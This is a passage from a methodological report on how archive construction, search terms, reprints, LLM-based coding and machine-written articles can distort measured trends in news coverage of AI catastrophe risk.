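The six-country paper gives the exact version of GPT-4o it used, which helps others repeat the study. The 27-country paper gives only "GPT-4o", a name that covers several versions. Even an exact name doesn't help once a company withdraws the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model they can download and keep, as Sobhy did. They may lose little accuracy, since Nakamura and colleagues found that downloadable models performed about as well as commercial ones. Kunjar and colleagues found a larger gap,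 but the downloadable models they tested were fairly small. A team that has to change models partway through should relabel the earlier articles with the new model.

### Does a model's training skew its labels?

A language model may miscode an article because its training data includes later news. For example, an article from October 2022 might say that some researchers are "worried about where this is heading". A model trained on news from 2023, in which many similar sentences were followed by the word "extinction", might label this one as existential. A human coder who remembers 2023 could make the same mistake.

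Two studies of French headlines looked for problems of this kind. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026) compared how often three models agreed with one another in each year from 2022 to 2025, and didn't find the pattern that memorised coverage would produce. This is weak evidence, because models that had learned the same bias would still agree. The comparison with human coders is better evidence, because people coded 400 headlines without seeing the models' answers and agreement was good, with a kappa of at least 0.76 for the two main frames.

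Sobhy checked the headlines published after 7 October 2023 separately. Humans and models agreed slightly less in that period on whether a headline contained any charged wording, with a kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.46 overall. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

AI news raises a further problem, because the models come from companies that the articles are about. GPT-4o's maker, OpenAI, appears throughout the news that GPT-4o labelled, and its chief executive signed the extinction statement. The model was presumably also trained on many arguments about whether AI is dangerous. This could lead it to label a vague warning as existential risk, or to miss existential risk in an article that criticises OpenAI. None of the studies here tests for either error.

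*Conduct Under Pressure* did a related check using coders that included two models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The coders judged conversations with models from those companies and others. Leaving out each company's coders in turn didn't remove the differences between companies. This result is encouraging, but the coders were judging how a chatbot behaved, not whether an article treated AI as a threat to humanity.

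A headline's wording may also influence a model more than its facts do. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models from four families differently worded versions of the same Chinese headlines, and the wording changed how severe and how misleading the models rated them. A model's rating of how alarming an AI article is might therefore partly reflect the headline's wording.

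Researchers could test for most of these problems. To check for hindsight, they could hand-code 500 articles from before ChatGPT's launch and 500 from 2024, then compare the model's false positive rates in the two sets. With samples of this size, they would have a fair chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. To check for company bias, they could replace "OpenAI" with an invented name in a few hundred articles and see whether the model's labels change.

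## How does the way an archive is assembled change the trend it shows?

An archive distorts a trend when it captures a larger share of the articles from one period than from another. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles about AI catastrophe in 2022 and 300 in 2023. By the time a researcher collects them, half of the 2022 pages have vanished, but only a fifth of the 2023 pages. The researcher finds 50 articles from the first year and 240 from the second, so a threefold rise looks like a 4.8-fold one. In general:

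observed growth = true growth × (share captured later ÷ share captured earlier)

Better coding can't solve this problem, because nobody can code an article that isn't in the collection.

### What the main archives hold

Three recent papers describe and compare the main sources of news text: Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Media Cloud 2.0*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026), in *Infini-News*, and Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*. Each source has its own way of bending a trend:

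| Source | What it holds | What it lacks | Main threat to a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexis and Factiva | Text licensed from publishers, some of it decades old | Many online-only and niche outlets | Outlets join and leave as contracts change |
| Media Cloud | A searchable index of 1.8 billion online stories | Many paywalled stories, and text to download | New outlets arrive in batches |
| GDELT | Links to online news, with themes and tone scores | The articles themselves | Outages and duplicates |
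| Common Crawl News | Text of about 1.36 billion articles since August 2016 | Paywalled articles | Publishers block its crawler |
| Google Search | Links to pages that Google has indexed | A published rule for what it returns | It may favour recent pages |
| Scraping (downloading pages from publishers' sites) | Whatever is still online | Deleted and paywalled pages | Old pages have had longer to vanish |

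Nexis and Factiva are the best of these for paywalled newspapers, but their contents change. Lazzaroni and colleagues point out that commercial archives drop outlets when contracts expire. *Estimating data center water use* (2026), which charts Nexis results over a decade, warns that changes in the indexed sources may affect the yearly counts. Nerlich's count of articles on existential risk since 2005 also came from Nexis, so part of the growth in that count could come from Nexis adding publications.

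Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the open web, has the opposite problem. Its news archive reached its highest monthly total, 18.1 million articles, in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The total fell noticeably from about the middle of 2023, around the time many publishers told Common Crawl's crawler not to collect their pages. Lazzaroni and colleagues think OpenAI's announcement of its own web crawler in August 2023 probably prompted many publishers to review their rules, but they don't claim to have proved that this caused the fall. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state media articles taken from Common Crawl's general web archive, includes a similar warning about its trends.

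The AI boom may have made the open record of AI news less complete by leading publishers to block crawlers. If the archive captured 30% of articles in 2022 and 20% in 2024 (both invented figures), a true threefold rise in extinction stories would look like a doubling. Using shares instead of counts would help only if the publishers that block crawlers cover AI much as other publishers do. Publishers angry enough to block AI companies might also be more critical of them in print.

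Media Cloud's total has declined since 2022 too. Bermejo and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that websites may have become stricter about automated access, or that fewer of them now offer RSS feeds, the machine-readable lists of new articles through which Media Cloud finds most stories. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023), a study of sudden surges in news coverage, mentions that some outlets that offer feeds include only a fraction of their articles in them.

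The Tow Center used Media Cloud for its charts of ChatGPT coverage. If the archive was already losing stories in early 2023, raw counts would understate the growth. Media Cloud also reports the percentage of all stories that match a search, which largely corrects for a general decline. Anyone who repeats the Tow Center's search today will use a different system, because Media Cloud's staff replaced the old one in December 2023 and finished reprocessing the older stories in September 2025.

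Gaps in an archive can be sudden as well as gradual. GDELT's main database of article records has nothing from the evening of 14 June 2025 to the early hours of 2 July, which Klimin links to a failure in Google's cloud services. Because the gap covers 54% of June, AI coverage would appear to halve that month and recover in July on a monthly chart, and a reader could easily mistake both changes for responses to news events.

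Klimin rebuilt part of the missing record from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, recovering 281,620 articles, about 14% of the number GDELT would normally have recorded. When he tested the method on a week that GDELT had recorded in full, only 41% of the articles he recovered matched GDELT's records. Two archives of the same week's news can therefore contain largely different articles, even when a researcher tries to make them match.

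### How do real collections shrink?

In both of their studies, Allaham and colleagues began with links from GDELT and ended with about 3.5% of them or slightly less:

| Step | Six-country study | 27-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Links from GDELT | 921,057 | 1,218,058 |
| Left after checking outlets against a list | 178,172 | 235,636 |
| Left after removing outlets without a suitable political rating | (no such step) | 163,314 |
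| Articles with retrievable text | 31,252 | 42,853 |

Most of the loss came from limiting the archive to Media Cloud's directory of 1,064 English-language news sources, rather than from paywalls. The directory was a sensible choice because it kept out press releases. Technology companies probably issued far more press releases about AI after ChatGPT appeared, and including them would have inflated the growth in AI news and reduced the share of it that was about catastrophe.

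The last step is more worrying because it depends on what a publisher lets people read for free. In the six-country study, 366 of the articles that reported a harm came from The New York Times, only slightly more than the 347 from the technology site Mashable. The newspaper's paywall is a likely reason its count was so low.

This kind of loss can also distort shares. Suppose 300 of 10,000 AI articles, or 3%, are about catastrophe. If a program can download only 10% of those, perhaps because many are essays for subscribers, but 20% of the rest, it collects 30 articles about catastrophe and 1,940 others. Catastrophe then makes up about 1.5% of the collection, half its true share. If the newspapers later remove their paywalls, the share will seem to double even if coverage hasn't changed.

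Neither study reports what share of each year's pages the program retrieved. This matters little for the studies' own results, which treat January 2022 to October 2024 as one period, but it would matter to anyone who used the data to chart catastrophe coverage month by month. GDELT supplies links to the lost articles as well as the surviving ones, so a researcher could calculate the retrieval rate for each outlet and month and weight the surviving articles accordingly. In the opening example, each surviving article from 2022 would count as 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and each from 2023 as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, which gives the true totals of 100 and 300. Klimin published weights of this kind for each source and day. Such weights work only if the surviving articles resemble the lost ones.

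A page can also change after it is published. An article from October 2022 might gain a paragraph about ChatGPT in 2023 but keep its original date, so a later scrape would count it as coverage of ChatGPT from before its release. *Beyond time delays* (Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues, 2024) examines how scraping distorts measures of the news that people read online. Copies saved close to publication, as in Common Crawl and Media Cloud, mostly avoid this problem.

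### What Google Search may have done to the sixfold rise

Ryazanov and colleagues also discarded most of what their searches returned, including thousands of duplicates and thousands of pages that mentioned AI only outside the article. Old pages often display links to new stories, so a recipe from August 2022 could match a search for "AI" in 2023 because a headline about ChatGPT appeared beside it. The researchers were right to remove such pages, which would have been counted as AI articles from before ChatGPT's launch and hidden some of the growth in coverage.

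The bigger uncertainty comes from articles that Google never returned. The researchers collected their data around June 2023, when the oldest articles were a year old and the newest a few weeks old. They mention signs that Google gives more weight to recent pages but say it is hard to tell whether this affected their sample. If Google found half of the relevant articles from before ChatGPT's launch and 80% of those from after it, the actual rise in AI news would have been about fourfold rather than sixfold.

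Google's limit on search results may also have distorted the trend. The team ran 54 searches, each covering one keyword on one website for the whole year, which returned an average of 288 articles each. Google usually shows no more than a few hundred results per search, however many pages match. If searches on the busiest sites reached that limit, Google's ranking would have determined how many articles came from each half of the year. Searching each month separately would have reduced this risk.

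Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of the MSN articles date from before ChatGPT's launch, which might also be a result of searching with Google. Google may have returned few of Fox's older pages, and MSN, which republishes other outlets' work, may have taken some of its older pages down. Fox may instead have ignored AI until the launch. Searching Media Cloud for the same sites and months would help distinguish between these explanations.

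Ryazanov and colleagues don't think these biases seriously undermine their data, and they are probably right about their main finding, the increase in danger-related language. They measured that language as a share of the language in the articles they found, so the increase would be wrong only if Google favoured different kinds of article in the two periods, such as calm ones before the launch and alarming ones after it. The sixfold growth in volume is based on the number of articles found, so it could be wrong even if Google favoured the same kinds of article in both periods. AI news certainly grew a lot, but the exact multiple is doubtful.

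### When search terms change their meaning

A search term can find more articles in a later year because journalists have started using it more often for the same technology. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about facial recognition software in each of two years. In the first year, 40 of them call the software "AI" and the rest call it "machine learning" or "an algorithm". In the second year, 80 call it "AI". A search for "AI" finds twice as many articles in the second year, although the number of articles about the software hasn't changed.

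The simplest check for relabelling is to search for a specific technology, such as facial recognition, and see what proportion of the articles use the word "AI" each year. Another is to add "machine learning" to the search. Ryazanov and colleagues did this and found the term redundant, which suggests relabelling was a small problem on their 18 sites between mid-2022 and mid-2023. It could be a large one in a study that goes back to 2010.

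"ChatGPT" is an extreme case because no news story used the word before the launch. A search for "AI or ChatGPT" therefore includes a term that can match articles only in the second half of the study. Ryazanov and colleagues found 209 articles that mentioned the chatbot without mentioning AI and left them out of most of the analysis. These were only 3% of the collection, so including them would have made little difference. In later years, a search for "ChatGPT" alone could create the reverse problem by missing articles that name only Claude or Gemini.

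The choice of search terms can also favour some risks over others. Allaham and colleagues took 31 of the terms for their six-country study from articles in The New York Times and nine more from reports in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures. The list includes "deepfake", "facial recognition", "predictive policing" and "driverless car", so an article about a wrongful arrest could be collected without using the words "artificial intelligence".

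The list has no such terms for catastrophe. It includes "general artificial intelligence" but omits the usual "artificial general intelligence", as well as "superintelligence" and "extinction". Most articles about extinction would still match because they mention "artificial intelligence" or ChatGPT. But the extra terms bring in more articles about present harms, which makes catastrophe a smaller share of the total.

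Including articles that mention AI only in passing can also produce a false trend. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles mainly about AI in each of two years, and five each year are about catastrophe. Another 20 articles mention AI briefly in the first year, and 150 do in the second because more companies bring it up in their financial results. The share of articles mentioning AI that are about catastrophe falls from 4.2% to 2%, even though the articles mainly about AI cover catastrophe just as often.

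Ryazanov and colleagues found that the average number of mentions per article rose from 8.8 before ChatGPT's launch to 11.8 after it. This suggests that articles mentioning AI only in passing probably didn't come to dominate their collection during that year, although the average could also rise if such articles multiplied while others became much more focused on AI. Counting only articles with AI in the headline or first paragraph, as Vicsek and colleagues did, gives a more stable basis for comparison, but it excludes articles on other subjects that mention extinction in a single paragraph.

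### Outlets that join and leave

The Danish news archive Infomedia grew from 20 sources in 1997 to 1,389 in 2014, and growth like this can change the trend an archive shows. *Web data mining for public health purposes* (2019), which used Infomedia to track news about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, deals with this by counting articles separately for all sources (1,622) and for the eight national newspapers that were in the archive throughout (390). Those eight newspapers are a fixed panel, so their trend can't come from new outlets joining.

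Media Cloud has also grown unevenly. Its staff added a group of European sources in 2013 and a large international batch in 2017. The 2017 addition complicates studies of AI coverage because news about AI was rising quickly at about the same time. *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian news that used Media Cloud, warns that the archive doesn't guarantee complete coverage over time.

A fixed panel leaves out every outlet that started during the study. If young technology sites published most of the new articles about extinction, a panel of eight old newspapers wouldn't show the growth. The best approach is to report both counts, as the Danish study did. When both rise by a similar amount, new outlets probably didn't cause the increase.

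### One report in fifty newspapers

Reprints make it hard to say what counts as one article. Suppose journalists write 10 reports about extinction risk from AI in one year, and each appears in two newspapers. The next year they write 20, and each appears in ten newspapers because news agencies have picked up the subject. The number of original reports has doubled, but the number of published articles has risen tenfold, from 20 to 200.

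Both figures are correct. The first measures how much reporting journalists did, and the second measures how often the subject appeared in newspapers. Lazzaroni and colleagues kept duplicates in their version of the Common Crawl archive so that researchers could study reprinting. Most studies of AI news remove duplicates, which is reasonable for analysing language but probably understates how widely a big agency story spread. When agencies cover a warning such as the extinction statement, hundreds of outlets reprint the story, so removing duplicates may flatten the spikes that researchers are looking for.

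### What does machine-written news do to the counts?

Since 2022, AI has written some of the articles about AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly written by AI.

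The proportion varied a great deal:

| Type of article | Flagged as partly or wholly AI-written |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller newspapers | 9.3% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| English-language articles | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |

Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the audit, also developed Pangram, so they have an interest in showing that it works. They report a false positive rate of about 0.001% on news, which would mean about two wrongly flagged articles in the whole collection. In a test, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels. Russell and colleagues think the two programs probably treat mixed texts differently. Even if a fifth of the flagged articles were false alarms, about 7% of the total would still be partly or wholly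 machine-written.

Even if newspapers would have published none of the flagged articles without AI, those articles would have raised the total article count by only 10%, and the count for science and technology by 19%. This is far too small to explain the surge in AI news after ChatGPT's launch. The timing doesn't fit either. Russell and colleagues traced the past work of ten reporters who had several flagged articles, and found almost no AI text before 2023 but more than 40% in 2025. Machine-written news is therefore a bigger problem for comparisons between 2023 and 2026 than for comparisons between 2022 and 2023.

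The audit didn't measure tone, so we can only guess how machine-written articles affect it. Suppose that articles about AI by human journalists have an average tone of −0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, and that machine-written ones average +0.10. If 16% of the articles are machine-written, the overall average rises to about −0.07, although no journalist has become more positive. The effect could also go the other way if a chatbot regularly ends articles with a sentence about "risks and concerns", which would raise every count that relies on those words.

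Researchers could find out by scoring the flagged and unflagged articles separately. They can't rely on newspapers to label the machine-written ones, because only five of 100 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand disclosed AI use. They would also need the same version of the detector for every year. According to the team's website, AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026), they have added articles up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the older ones with a newer version of Pangram, which makes comparisons over time more reliable.

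Machine-written text is less of a problem for studies that rely on large newspapers, except when they include opinion pieces. In The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Arguments about extinction are likely to appear in opinion pages, so machine-written text may be more common in catastrophe coverage than in these newspapers as a whole.

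In the conference version of the audit, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) add that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain made-up claims. If a program invents a scientist's warning about extinction and a newspaper prints it, the article belongs in a count of what the news contained, but it isn't evidence that the scientist gave the warning.

### What would a perfect archive still lack?

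Even a complete collection of articles would not show how prominent each one was. A front-page investigation and a short item at the bottom of a website count equally. Licensed databases often record the page number of a printed article, but this is a poor guide to the story's place on a home page, which may change every hour.

Lazzaroni and colleagues note that their archive also has no comments, engagement figures or other information about readers. In a count of articles, thirty articles with 1,000 readers each look like 30 times as much coverage as one article with a million readers, even though they reach fewer people. Archives usually leave out photographs and illustrations as well.

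Television needs a separate archive. The GDELT Project turns the closed captions of news broadcasts into lists of the words and phrases used in each ten-minute block. These lists are useful for tracking a word like "ChatGPT", but less so for tracking whether a report linked two words. "AI" and "extinction" could appear in the same block because a report on chipmakers came just before one on endangered species. A researcher would have to check the captions or the video to tell whether the two were connected. None of the content analyses described here covers podcasts, where guests may discuss AI risk for hours.

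Articles don't show why an editor chose to run them. A newspaper might run a story about extinction because the editor was worried, because a rival had run one, or because a similar headline had attracted many readers the week before. *When it Rains, it Pours* makes the related point that the causes of surges in coverage are very hard to establish because news organisations react to one another. Interviews with editors, or internal records of how stories performed, would be better evidence of editors' reasons than more articles.

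### Questions to ask about a claimed trend

1. Is it a trend in the number of articles or in their share, and if it is a share, what is the total?
2. Did the archive's overall size change during the same period?
3. Does the trend also appear in a fixed set of outlets?
4. When did the researchers collect the articles, and what proportion did they manage to retrieve from each year?
5. Would the search terms have found a similar story in the earliest year?
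6. Does the trend survive if reprints and passing mentions are counted differently?
7. Does an archive with different weaknesses show the same thing?
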